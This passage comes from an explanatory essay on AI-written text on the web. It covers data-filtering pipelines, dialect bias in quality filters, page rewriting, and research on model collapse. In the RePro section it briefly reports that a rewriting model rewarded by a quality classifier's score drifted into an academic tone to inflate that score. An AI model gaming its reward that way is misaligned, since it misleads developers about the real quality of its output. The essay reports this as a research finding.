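
### Six tests of what AI does to web text

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about how AI is changing the web. They took 33 monthly samples between August 2022 and May 2025, measured one feature of the text for each belief, and checked whether that feature correlated with the amount of AI text in the sample. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two were unrelated.

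| Belief | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas are becoming more alike | Average similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| False statements are becoming more common | Share of checked claims that proved false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Writing is becoming more cheerful | Share of pages that software rated positive | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Articles link to fewer sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
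| Text is longer but says less | How much the text shrinks when compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Individual styles are disappearing | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the results for similarity in meaning and positive tone were statistically significant, and both would survive a standard correction for running six tests.

To compare meanings, the researchers used software that turns each page into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that pages about similar things get similar lists. Two pages score close to 1 if their embeddings point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. Pairs of pages with AI text averaged 0.0701, a third higher than the 0.0526 for pairs of other pages. Both averages are close to zero, as expected when most pairs are about unrelated subjects. The difference in tone was much larger, with AI pages averaging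 a positive-sentiment score of 0.7042, about twice the 0.3400 of other pages.

The lack of a significant result for accuracy is weak evidence that accuracy has held up. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles, with some overlap, so the test covered at most about eight articles a month, far too few to detect a modest change in the error rate. The test also could not detect omissions, because they add no false statements.

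The result for style is also inconclusive. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to count as significant, so the test could easily miss a real but weaker effect. Three-character sequences are also a crude measure of style. Bestvater and colleagues counted specific habits instead and found clear changes between 2023 and 2026 on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Em dashes became about twice as common, as did words typical of AI writing, such as "delve" and "testament". Commas before the last item in a list became 63 per cent more common. In a survey by Dolezal and colleagues, 83 per cent of the Americans asked about style thought, perhaps correctly, that individual writing styles were giving way to a uniform voice.

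### Why 33 months of correlations do not establish cause

AI's share of the text rose over most of this period, so anything else that rose steadily, such as consumer prices, would correlate with it. Dolezal and colleagues compared the monthly values without removing these shared trends. Neighbouring months also resemble each other, so the 33 months contain less information than 33 independent observations would, and the p-values are probably too small.

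Changes in page length could produce a trend in similarity without any change in what people say. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservative comments on Reddit had become more alike after late 2022. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any link to topic, author or date. The random comments still reproduced 81 per cent of the difference between conservatives and liberals. Comments had been getting shorter until about 2022, and the end of that decline appeared in the similarity measure as a shift in opinion. A corrected measure showed that the two political camps had grown more alike between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

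It is uncertain how much this affects the web result, because some embedding programs are much more sensitive to length than others. Liu and Shu tested three programs, though not the one Dolezal and colleagues used, by cutting the same comments to different lengths. Even the least sensitive program's scores ranged from 0.125 to 0.151, a wider range than the gap between AI and human pages. Scores from different programs are not strictly comparable, but a gap this small needs to be checked for the effect of length.

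Comparing AI pages directly with human pages avoids the problem of shared trends, but the two groups contain different mixes of pages. In He and Govindan's Common Crawl sample, 80 per cent of mostly AI-written sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 60 per cent of the others. Commercial sites such as plumbers' websites tend to be cheerful and similar to each other, whether a person or an AI writes them. The software for rating tone also read only the first 500 characters of each page, which on a business site is often a welcome message. Some of the difference in tone is therefore probably due to the larger share of commercial sites in the AI group.

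A fairer test would follow the same sites over time. He and Govindan found 4,774 sites whose pages became markedly more machine-like after ChatGPT's release, about fourteen times as many as expected by chance. Researchers could examine each site's tone and subject matter before and after the change, using pages of similar length, and compare the results with those from similar sites that never changed.

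### Evidence from editing and petitions

Experiments provide more direct evidence that AI narrows meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared how people and three language models revised the same essays. People made small changes that moved the essays' meanings in many directions, while the models made larger changes that moved them in a common direction. Since all the revisions started from the same drafts, differences in topic or type of page cannot explain the result. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models often changed the writer's conclusion. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph may therefore publish an opinion that is no longer quite their own, and a detector that flags the page will not show what changed.

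The evidence on tone is weaker but points the same way. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares English-language petitions from four countries before and after the platform added an AI writing tool. The later petitions were modestly more positive, mainly because they contained fewer neutral sentences. The share of negative sentences did not fall on average, but it varied less between petitions. Other changes on the platform could have contributed to these differences, and the later group includes people who ignored the tool. But the study compares texts of the same kind, and the shift it found is much smaller than the twofold gap between AI and human web pages.

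## How filters and rewriting shape a training corpus

A web page affects a model only if a developer keeps it, and developers keep very few. For its Olmo 3 models, the Allen Institute for AI started with 252.6 billion page captures from Common Crawl and trained on 3.15 billion of them, about one in eighty. Many of the rest were repeats, spam or text in languages other than English, and a model trained on them would be worse. But some of the same filters seem to remove a disproportionate share of dialect and informal writing. Some developers now also have language models rewrite pages that would otherwise be filtered out.

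### From crawl to corpus

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the process in detail. The developers combined 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from the end of 2024. Software first extracted the text from each page's code. Extractors try to drop menus, advertisements, headers and footers, so if the town's website says in a footer that AI wrote the summary of the footbridge meeting, that line may disappear here. The pages then went through these steps:

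| Step | Removed | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against spam, adult sites and malformed text; English only | 84.6% of pages | 38.8 billion |
| Exact duplicates | 67% of pages | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicates | 23% of pages | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | 14% of text | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by quality and topic | About 67% of pages | 3.15 billion |

The first row combines several filters. In older pipelines, language identification accounted for much of the text removed at this stage. It removed 61.69 per cent of web text by size in *Dolma* (2024), and it was the main reason only 48 per cent of documents remained at the same stage in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023). Developers who want a language other than English start with far less text. In one crawl that *From Data to Device* (2026) analyses, 0.83 per cent of pages were in German, and about a tenth of those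 remained after the other rules were applied and duplicates were removed.

Common Crawl visits the same sites repeatedly, which is why two thirds of the pages left after the first step were exact copies. The one-in-eighty figure therefore greatly overstates how much distinct writing the pipeline discards. When several pages were nearly identical, the developers kept the one crawled most recently. That is usually sensible, but if the Swedish rabbit breeder has a chatbot polish a few sentences on an old page, the pipeline may keep the polished version and discard the original.

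Some developers also remove pages that are similar in meaning. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus built at the Chinese company Meituan, where this step removed 19.4 per cent of the pages that had survived earlier checks for duplicates. The step targets templated pages, such as salary calculators that differ only in the name of the state. It might also rate hundreds of council summaries as similar because the same assistant wrote them in the same format, even though each describes a different meeting. Even among the most similar pairs of pages, 37.5 per cent of the matches were false, and requiring several matches before deletion reduced this only to 28 per cent.

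The rules against malformed text also remove good pages. Li and colleagues calculated that the conventional set would have kept 32.6 per cent of their 39.1 billion pages, while their revised set kept 87.3 per cent. One old rule rejected pages with too few alphabetic characters, which eliminated scientific pages full of formulas. Another rejected pages of 50 words or fewer. Li and colleagues lowered that limit to 25 and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from all these rules. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer pipeline, estimates that standard rules would remove 80 to 88 per cent of its web text on those subjects.

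Developers had a reason to look for losses of scientific and mathematical text, because they test their models on those subjects. Measuring how much dialect or personal testimony the filtering rules remove would take a similar effort, and someone would first have to decide how to identify such writing.

### How a quality filter learns what to keep

Rules can detect a garbled page but not a badly argued one, so most pipelines add a model-based quality filter. Running a large language model on every page would cost too much. Li and colleagues instead used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to score 500,000 pages for qualities such as writing, coherence, completeness, safety and knowledge. They then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores from the text and ran it on the whole collection.

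A page had to reach a minimum score on each of four measures: writing, coherence, completeness and safety. This reduced the collection from 34.2 to 23.2 billion pages. After removing duplicates, the developers applied another threshold to the combined scores for knowledge, educational value, helpfulness and reasoning. GPT-4o had scored about one page for every 78,000 that the small model scored. If GPT-4o marked down a dialect in those pages, the small model could do the same across billions more.

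The choice of threshold can matter more than the scores. In *From Data to Device*, the developers rated German pages for educational value. A minimum score of 1 kept 48 per cent of the words, a minimum of 2 kept 17 per cent, and a minimum of 3 kept 4 per cent.

The instructions to the scoring model serve as an appraisal policy because they define what is worth keeping. The criteria in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) include factual accuracy, coherence, information density, grammatical correctness and thematic depth. The six-hundred-word summary of the footbridge meeting would probably score well on most of these. A transcript of the roofer's speech would probably lose marks for grammar and density, because people speaking in public leave sentences unfinished and repeat points.

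Neither JoyAI's nor CuraWeb's published criteria include whether the writer witnessed what the page describes or whether any other source records it. An archivist would ask both questions early on. A developer could easily add the first to a scoring prompt. The second is harder because a model that scores one page at a time can't check it against others. Still, a developer can publish a written prompt for outsiders to criticise, an advantage Booms would have recognised.

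Other filters learn from examples instead of instructions, which makes their selection criteria harder to see. The Olmo 3 filter is a small classifier trained to distinguish good texts from ordinary web pages. The good texts came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, a collection of AI-written instructions and answers, and two collections of chatbot conversations, one of them WildChat. A page therefore scores well if its wording resembles an explanation or a chatbot's reply.

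These scores also determine how often a page appears in the training data. The developers sorted pages into 24 topics and ranked them within each topic, so they compared a page about politics only with other political pages. In their example, they discard the bottom 40 per cent and repeat the top 5 per cent seven times.

To decide how much of each topic to include, the developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them and calculated which mixture should give the best results. That mixture contained far more science, technology and software development than the web does. When they trained larger test models on it, results got worse on 13 of 54 tasks, none by much. But the tests emphasise science, medicine, mathematics and code, so the procedure doesn't favour pages about a bridge closure, for example, unless such pages improve the test results.

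### African American Language under 16 filters

C4 used a cruder filter for offensive text, dropping every page that contained a word from a block list. Researchers showed in 2021 that this disproportionately removed African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many African Americans speak. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports that the list removed about 8 per cent of all pages, but 37 per cent of those that software identified as African American Language. The filter also changed which features of the dialect remained. Sentences that leave out "is", as in "he running", were the most common feature before filtering and much rarer afterwards.

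A 2022 study by Gururangan and colleagues found that a quality filter modelled on the one used for GPT-3 favoured American school newspapers from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as an example of how developers' values enter the definition of quality.

Some later pipelines replaced the block list. The final pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) no longer checks a page's text for bad words, though it still screens web addresses. CuraWeb uses a safety score, which can in principle distinguish a slur from a quotation or a song lyric. These changes may not have helped dialect speakers, because classifiers can learn the same bias as the list.

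Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages from RedPajama-v2, a large collection that developers filter themselves. They used equal numbers of pages that software had classified as African American Language or as the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American Language pages lower scores on average, which makes those filters more likely to remove them. Two of the other three were trained using Wikipedia as an example of good text.

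They also measured how much African American Language appears in 12 corpora. It made up 0.18 per cent of documents in RedPajama-v2 and 0.007 per cent in its predecessor, RedPajama. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only the FineWeb pages that score well for educational value, had 0.0009 per cent, about one-thirtieth of the share in a sample of FineWeb.

All these numbers depend on the software that identified the dialect, which researchers had developed on tweets. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check its choices in C4. They found features of the dialect in 45 per cent of the texts to which the software gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 per cent of those with a probability above 0.9. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The filter experiment used pages with a probability of at least 0.8. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4, most of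 its "African American" pages may not have contained the dialect, and some of the low filter scores may have been justified. The experiment also compared average scores, so it doesn't show how many pages a real threshold would remove.

Another experiment tested the filters on hip hop lyrics, tweets and recorded conversations with African American speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the lyrics or tweets. Deas and colleagues note that transcripts of such conversations are rare online, and suggest that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's presence more than filtering does. The experiment included no conversations in mainstream English, so it can't show that the filters treat the dialects equally. Still, it suggests that the roofer's words might have got past a filter if the town had posted the transcript.

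Keeping more existing pages would not necessarily give a truer picture. The annotators thought that 51 per cent of the C4 texts in which they found features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those seemed to be machine-written, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. The block list had also removed many texts that the annotators considered offensive or stereotyped.

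### Rewriting pages before training

Developers have begun to rewrite rejected pages because they are running short of good new text. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) took pages that had passed the basic rules and used Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to identify each page's purpose and write an improved version. A classifier selected the top 10 per cent of the new versions, which the researchers mixed with the top 10 per cent of the original pages. About 82 per cent of the new texts came from pages that the filter would otherwise have excluded.

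They tested the models on 22 tasks, scored so that guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100. Adding the rewritten text to the filtered originals raised the average score by 1.0 point for a model with one billion parameters, 1.3 points for three billion and 2.5 points for seven billion. Rewritten text alone did worse than the originals alone at both model sizes where they tried it. The originals also had the most varied vocabulary, measured by the number of different word pairs in samples of equal length.

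The rewriting model can add content as well as remove it. Nguyen and colleagues told it to fill gaps and expand on existing points. It changed the meaning most when the original was short, had little content or jumped between unrelated topics. A three-line notice from a village club could become a longer account with details no member supplied. The researchers acknowledge the risk of invented facts, although their models did somewhat better on tests of truthfulness.

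In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) tried to make rewriting more faithful. They trained small models, with one and four billion parameters, by rewarding them for text that scored well on quality and kept the original's meaning, structure and approximate length. In a sample of 30,000 pages, the rewrites kept 95 per cent of the originals' key points. A model without this training, given the same task, tended to produce shorter text that read like a summary.

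Rewarding faithfulness to the original page also improved performance. In the smallest test models, the full method raised the average score from 19.0 to about 21.7, but only to 19.5 without the rewards for faithfulness. Even developers who care only about performance therefore have a reason to preserve what the original page said. Across model sizes, the method improved scores by 3.7 to 14.5 per cent relative to training on original pages alone. The smallest model gained the most, whereas the gains in *Recycling the Web* grew with model size, so it is unclear from these experiments how much rewriting would help a model hundreds of times larger.

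By this measure, rewriting loses much less than the footbridge summary did, but a page can keep all its key points and still lose its author's voice. In 100 examples that Yu and Xiong examined, the most common change was paraphrasing, which included correcting grammar and making sentences more fluent. The next most common was removing irrelevant material such as advertisements and metadata, which could include the date or the author's name, depending on what counted as metadata. A faithful rewrite of the roofer's testimony would probably still mention the dialysis three times a week, but its wording would be like that of everyone else's rewritten testimony.

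### How much of a corpus is rewritten

Olmo 3's developers describe its main pretraining corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens as natural data. They then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, chosen to improve particular skills, in a stage called midtraining. About 58 per cent of that smaller mixture is labelled "synth", for synthetic, which covers both text that models wrote from scratch and rewritten pages. This synthetic text makes up roughly 1 per cent of the tokens in the two stages combined.

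That 1 per cent probably has more influence than its size suggests, since developers save midtraining for the material they most want a model to learn. "Natural" text is anything the developers did not generate themselves, including many web pages written by chatbots, which were already online when the developers finished collecting pages at the end of 2024.

One of the synthetic sources began as conversations between people on Reddit. The developers selected forums on academic subjects and had a small OpenAI model turn posts and comments into multiple-choice questions. The mixture included about 5.9 billion tokens of these questions. In a smaller experiment, adding similar data improved results on a well-known multiple-choice exam by 3 points. A student's complaint about a confusing lecture might become a thermodynamics question that contains nothing about the student.

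Other developers rely on synthetic text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* lists it as one of four main sources of pretraining data. The share of synthetic text in Olmo 3's training data is a poor guide to the share in the leading commercial models, whose developers have more computing power for rewriting and other reasons to do it.

### Whether filters favour AI-written text

If quality filters score AI-written pages higher than human ones, AI text will make up a larger share of the corpus than of the web. There is reason to suspect they do, since the Olmo 3 filter was trained with chatbot conversations as examples of good text, and scoring models give high scores to the fluent, well-organised prose that chatbots produce.

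*RePro* contains some indirect evidence. Yu and Xiong scored original and rewritten pages with a widely used classifier, similar to the one for Olmo 3. To reach the top 10 per cent, an original page needed a score of about 0.018, a page rewritten by the best of the other methods needed about 0.03, and a page rewritten by their trained models needed more than 0.2. Having a model rewrite a page therefore raises its score a little, and training the model to produce high-quality text raises it a great deal. When Yu and Xiong used the classifier's own score as the reward, the rewriting model drifted into an academic tone, which was apparently an easy way to raise the score.

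Ordinary AI-written web pages are different because the models that write them were not trained to satisfy data filters. Many of these pages exist to sell something or attract clicks, and pipelines have several steps for removing advertising and templates. Filters could therefore reject more AI pages than human ones overall, while still accepting AI prose more often than human prose when the subject and purpose are the same.

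A fair test would compare AI and human texts about the same events. Researchers could collect the transcript, the clerk's minutes and an AI summary of each of several council meetings, then run them through several filters at the thresholds developers use. If the AI summaries pass more often than the clerks' minutes, the filters favour AI text of this kind. If both pass and the transcripts fail, the filters mainly favour summaries, whoever writes them. The second result would be worse, because publishing the full transcript wouldn't get it into a corpus.

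### What filtering gains and what it costs

The benefits of filtering are easy to measure. Yu and Xiong trained two identical models on equal amounts of web text, one on text chosen at random and the other on text chosen by a quality filter. The model trained on random text had an average score of 25.0, and the one trained on filtered text scored 28.6. Users of every background benefit from a model that interprets what they write more accurately and was trained on less spam and abuse.

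Strict filtering can also narrow a corpus more than good test scores require. The three most common topics account for 48.2 per cent of pages in FineWeb-Edu and 26.5 per cent in CuraWeb. When Li and colleagues trained the same model on each corpus, it averaged 44.3 per cent across ten tests with FineWeb-Edu and 48.1 per cent with CuraWeb. The corpora differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that developers can broaden a corpus without making the model worse.

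However, a corpus that covers a wide range of topics may not represent a wide range of people. CuraWeb's quality filter removed pages from online communities at well above the average rate, mostly for faults such as broken sentences and stray text. Much of what it removed was probably worthless, but people also use forums to describe their own illnesses, jobs and neighbours, often in broken sentences.

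Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more African American Language without its speakers' consent could expose private information or spread caricatures. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answer in mainstream English. But a model that answers in mainstream English may still need to understand other varieties, so these concerns are a stronger argument for choosing sources carefully, with speakers' involvement, than for leaving the dialect out.

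Developers already make exceptions for text they value, as CuraWeb did for science and code. They could do the same for public hearings, oral histories and interviews whose speakers have agreed to publication. So little of this material is online that keeping or removing it would hardly change a benchmark score. Developers could therefore keep it with little effect on their results, but they would never learn from ordinary testing that it was missing.

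## Model collapse and the loss of rare cases

When a developer trains a model on text that earlier models wrote, the new model can lose information that the earlier ones had. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) called this model collapse and found that rare material is lost first. This can happen because a finite sample happens not to contain the material, or because some step in the process favours other text. A larger sample reduces only the first kind of loss.

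### Loss by chance

Suppose 1 in 1,000 people in a region think the council should replace the footbridge with a ferry, and a developer draws 1,000 comments at random. Each comment has a 0.999 chance of not mentioning a ferry, so the chance that none of them mention one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If none do, a model that learns only from that sample and reproduces its proportions exactly will never propose a ferry, and neither will any model trained only on its output.

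In general, a form with frequency *p* is missing from a sample of *M* with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*. Riis (2026) points out in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that this process is not biased against rare forms. The expected share of ferry comments stays at 1 in 1,000 in every round, because samples with two or three ferry comments balance those with none. Population geneticists call the same process Wright–Fisher drift and use it to explain how a harmless gene can die out in a small population.

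But a share that reaches zero can't recover, so the losses add up. With samples of 1,000, the ferry has about a 73 per cent chance of vanishing within five rounds and 84 per cent within ten. Chance can also exaggerate a rare view. If the ferry survives ten rounds, its share has usually grown and averages about 6 in 1,000.

With a larger sample of 10,000 comments, the chance that the ferry goes unmentioned in one round drops to about 1 in 22,000. Training corpora run to trillions of words, so sampling alone won't eliminate a view held by one person in a thousand. The details at risk are those mentioned only once or twice, such as the roofer's account of the dialysis trips. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to the number of times the word occurred in the original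 corpus.

The formula also assumes that a model gives no chance to anything it has not seen, but real language models are more flexible. Riis argues that when a model can fall back on shorter contexts, a rare word often survives while the longer phrases around it disappear. To illustrate this, Riis trained a simple model on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction to predict each word from the previous two. Riis then had the model generate 120,000 tokens, refitted it to that output, and ran this cycle for ten generations. Rare combinations of words disappeared, and the prose became more generic.

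Opinions that people can place on a scale, such as how much they would pay to keep the bridge, lose their extremes in a similar way. Suppose a model describes the answers with a Gaussian, or bell curve, of variance σ². It generates *n* answers, and somebody refits the curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those answers most probable. The new variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own mean. A sample's own mean lies closer to its members than the true mean does, so these distances come out slightly too small:

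expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × old variance

With 100 answers per generation, the expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent each time, and about 37 per cent of the original variance remains after 100 generations.

Statisticians can correct this bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues proved that even with this correction, the variance in any one chain of models falls to zero with probability 1. This happens because random gains and losses multiply from one generation to the next. For example, a variance that rises by half and then falls by half ends at three quarters of its starting value. The average across chains stays constant because a few very large variances offset the shrinking variances in nearly all the others.

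However, this happens slowly. Suresh and colleagues found that the spread disappears after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each generation. With a million samples, that would take about a million generations of models, which no company will train. If chance were the only problem, there would be little to worry about at the scale of modern corpora.

### Loss by preference

Suppose instead that a group writes 10 per cent of all text, and that each pass through some process keeps its text at 0.8 times the rate of everyone else's. The ratio of the group's text to the rest starts at 10 to 90, or 0.111, and each pass multiplies it by 0.8. After five passes the ratio is 0.111 × 0.8⁵ = 0.036, which is a share of about 3.5 per cent. This result doesn't depend on sample size, so a developer who collects a hundred times as much text ends up with the same share.

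| Rounds | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 view has vanished (samples of 1,000) | Share left to a group that starts at 10% (kept at 0.8 times the usual rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 53% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 73% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 84% | 1.2% |

This happens only when the passes follow one another. If five developers each apply the same filter to the same human-written pages, each gets a corpus in which the share is 8.2 per cent. The share falls to 3.5 per cent if each round's text comes from a model trained on the previous round's selection. It also falls that far within a single generation if the same words pass through a microphone, a summary, a rule-based filter, a quality classifier and a rewriting model that all have the same bias.

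The figure of 0.8 is invented, and real stages may have different preferences or none.

A preference can also protect rare material. Riis shows that if agents publish whatever they generate, the public record drifts towards text that a model with a short memory could have written. If publication rewards quality, correctness or novelty, the record can keep a richer structure indefinitely. The proof covers only simple word-sequence models, though the result fits common sense. If an editor looked for testimony that no other source contains, each pass would raise the roofer's odds of staying in the record, but the quality filters that developers describe don't look for such testimony.

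### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues divide collapse into an early stage, in which a model loses information about the tail, and a late stage, in which its output barely resembles the original data. They attribute it to three kinds of error. The first is the sampling error described above. The second arises when a model is too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to answers that cluster around two values. The third comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best fit even with unlimited data.

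The language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting a text. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. For each 64-token block of the articles, the trained model then generated the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which the researchers used to train the next model, and they repeated the process with each new model.

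Later models did 20 to 28 points worse on real text when none of the original articles were kept, but only slightly worse when a random 10 per cent of the original data was included in every generation. The second result received much less attention, although its setup is closer to what a developer would do.

In the experiment's best-known example, the models received a passage about who designed medieval church towers. The first model continued it with muddled sentences about Perpendicular architecture, and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

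Later models systematically produced more of the sequences to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. These new sequences were accumulated errors, so they did not replace the unusual things that people had written.

These results do not isolate loss by chance, because the models generated text with beam search, which follows several possible continuations and keeps the most probable. This favoured common text in every generation. Shumailov and colleagues also observe that low-probability events are often relevant to marginalised groups, which is the usual reason for connecting collapse with fairness. But they tested how well the models predicted Wikipedia and did not measure how well the models represented any group.

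### Clinical notes without patients

An experiment on medical records is closer to archivists' concerns. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on real clinical documents and then on four successive generations of AI-written ones. They started from the same original model each time, so any deterioration had to come from the data.

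With 216,307 radiology reports as the starting point, the vocabulary fell from 12,078 different words to about 200. The interpretive part of the reports had varied greatly in length, but by the fourth generation 95 per cent of reports followed a narrow template. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample, while pneumonia and other common diagnoses remained. The rate of false reassurance, where a report sounds reassuring but misses a life-threatening condition, tripled to 40 per cent.

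The decline in notes on glaucoma patients would be harder to notice. The number of different words more than tripled, from 11,195 to 37,456, but most of the growth was irrelevant material. The terms that distinguish one type of glaucoma from another fell by 78.5 per cent. A hospital that monitored vocabulary size would have concluded that its notes were getting richer.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain losses this fast. Suresh and colleagues' result implies that a finding that appears in several hundred reports should take hundreds of generations to vanish, provided the synthetic datasets are about as large as the real one. Masses, nodules and fractures presumably appeared in at least that many of the 216,307 real reports, yet they were gone from the sample by the fourth generation. Most of the damage presumably came from errors in fitting the models and from the way they generate text,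 which favours typical reports. This would also explain why generating more synthetic text did not prevent collapse in He and colleagues' study, whereas mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved diversity.

No hospital trains its models this way. The loop contained no new patients, and no doctors corrected the drafts, whereas doctors do correct drafts written by AI scribes. The experiment shows how a closed loop would fail, and that the findings a doctor most needs to hear about disappear first. It doesn't show how many corrections or real notes would be enough to prevent this.

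### Keeping the old data

Critics of the 2024 experiments objected that developers don't discard old web data when they train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, proposed that developers add synthetic data to real data instead of replacing the real data with it. *Collapse or Thrive* (2025), by Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, compared three ways of doing this, using bell curves, another statistical method and the fine-tuning of language models.

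Models collapsed in every case when the latest synthetic batch replaced all real data. They stayed stable when they trained on all the real and synthetic data accumulated so far, even though the share of real data approached zero. When the data accumulated but each model trained on a fixed-size subset, performance slowly got worse.

Accumulation works because each new batch is a smaller share of the pool than the one before. The tenth synthetic batch makes up a tenth or less of the data, and the hundredth about a hundredth, so later errors have less effect. Kazdan and colleagues calculated the resulting limit for the bell curve, which Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) restate in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. With *n* samples per generation, the expected variance settles at a fraction sin(π/√*n*) ÷ (π/√*n*) of the original. That is 84 per cent for ten samples and 98.4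 per cent for a hundred, however many generations follow.

In practice, developers do something between accumulating everything and using a fixed subset. Olmo 3's developers, for example, kept old Common Crawl snapshots but trained on only a small part of them.

Other theoretical work has mostly supported the reply while adding conditions. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), proved that simple models collapse unless the data grow fast enough or stay in the training pool. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also found that growth can be enough, if the size of the synthetic samples increases faster than linearly over generations. In *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), Barzilai and Shamir showed that accumulation prevents collapse under standard statistical assumptions. They also constructed cases outside those assumptions where models collapse arbitrarily quickly,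 even with all the original data still in the training set.

Accumulation has a more basic limit for the historical record, because no method of mixing data can restore firsthand accounts that were never in the data. A developer who keeps the web of 2015 keeps its accounts of the bridges that towns closed that year, but the earliest text about a bridge closed in 2026 may be an AI summary. The summary would then be the earliest account that accumulation could preserve.

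### Disagreement about what collapse means

This dispute is partly about what "collapse" means. Qiao and colleagues note that the literature interprets the term in various ways, and they define it as shrinking variance. Shumailov and colleagues include any loss from the tail. Kazdan and colleagues ask whether a model's average error grows without limit. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define collapse as worsening performance, and others use the word for output that becomes random instead of uniform. If collapse means shrinking variance, the glaucoma notes might have seemed to improve for a while, since their vocabulary expanded.

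In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues criticised the field's inflated claims about model collapse. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises them as arguing that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and that the effect may be weaker in realistic training. Their argument is a fair reply to predictions that AI models will soon produce gibberish, but a weaker one to concerns about rare cases, because a model that is stable by one definition can be collapsing by another.

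Suppose accounts of home dialysis and similarly rare experiences make up 0.1 per cent of a test set, and a new model's error on them doubles. If its error on the rest is unchanged, its average error rises by about 0.1 per cent. Anyone looking at the average would call the model stable, and it would be stable by Kazdan and colleagues' criterion.

The evidence on how much synthetic text is safe is also divided. Xie and Hu report findings that even a small proportion can cause collapse and that larger models make it worse. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites work that puts the threshold near zero, but also a study in which a moderate amount of synthetic data helped preserve diversity. These studies differ in their models, tasks and definitions, so there is probably no single safe percentage.

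### One item from outside

A result from statistical physics received wide coverage in 2026 because it seemed to offer a very easy cure for model collapse. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied exponential families, a large class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. According to ICTP, the physics institute in Trieste where Marsili works, the final version appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026, with Di Sarra as an additional author.

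They first show that a model trained by maximum likelihood only on its own output always collapses and amplifies whatever bias it started with. In their simplest example, which can stand for a set of yes-or-no opinions, the model ends up producing only one answer. The probability that this answer is "yes" equals the share of "yes" at the start. If 60 per cent of residents want to keep the bridge, there is a 60 per cent chance that the model ends up answering only "keep" and a 40 per cent chance that it ends up answering only "close".

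Adding a single item from an outside source can prevent model collapse, however much text the model generates. One item among a billion makes no difference in ordinary statistics, but it can in a closed loop, because the model's errors have no consistent direction and the outside item always pulls the same way. A prior (a built-in assumption about plausible answers) can also help, but in one example it failed where outside data succeeded. Borkar (2025), in *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, likewise found that the long-run outcome is different if any outside source contributes, "howsoever minor".

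One new outside item has to be added in every generation, which some descriptions of the result leave out. Avoiding collapse here means only that the model does not get stuck producing one kind of answer, and it may still represent people inaccurately. If each outside item is chosen at random, a view held by 1 person in 1,000 will turn up about once in 1,000 generations. The model may have lost the view long before then, and may soon lose it again.

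Jangjoo and colleagues warn that large neural networks work very differently from the models they analysed, and Moore-Colyer reported in Live Science that they planned to test larger models next. Marsili thinks the method could also describe word of mouth and how culture passes from one generation to the next. In those cases, an archive serves much the same function, as a source that does not depend on the latest retelling.

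### When the selection is biased

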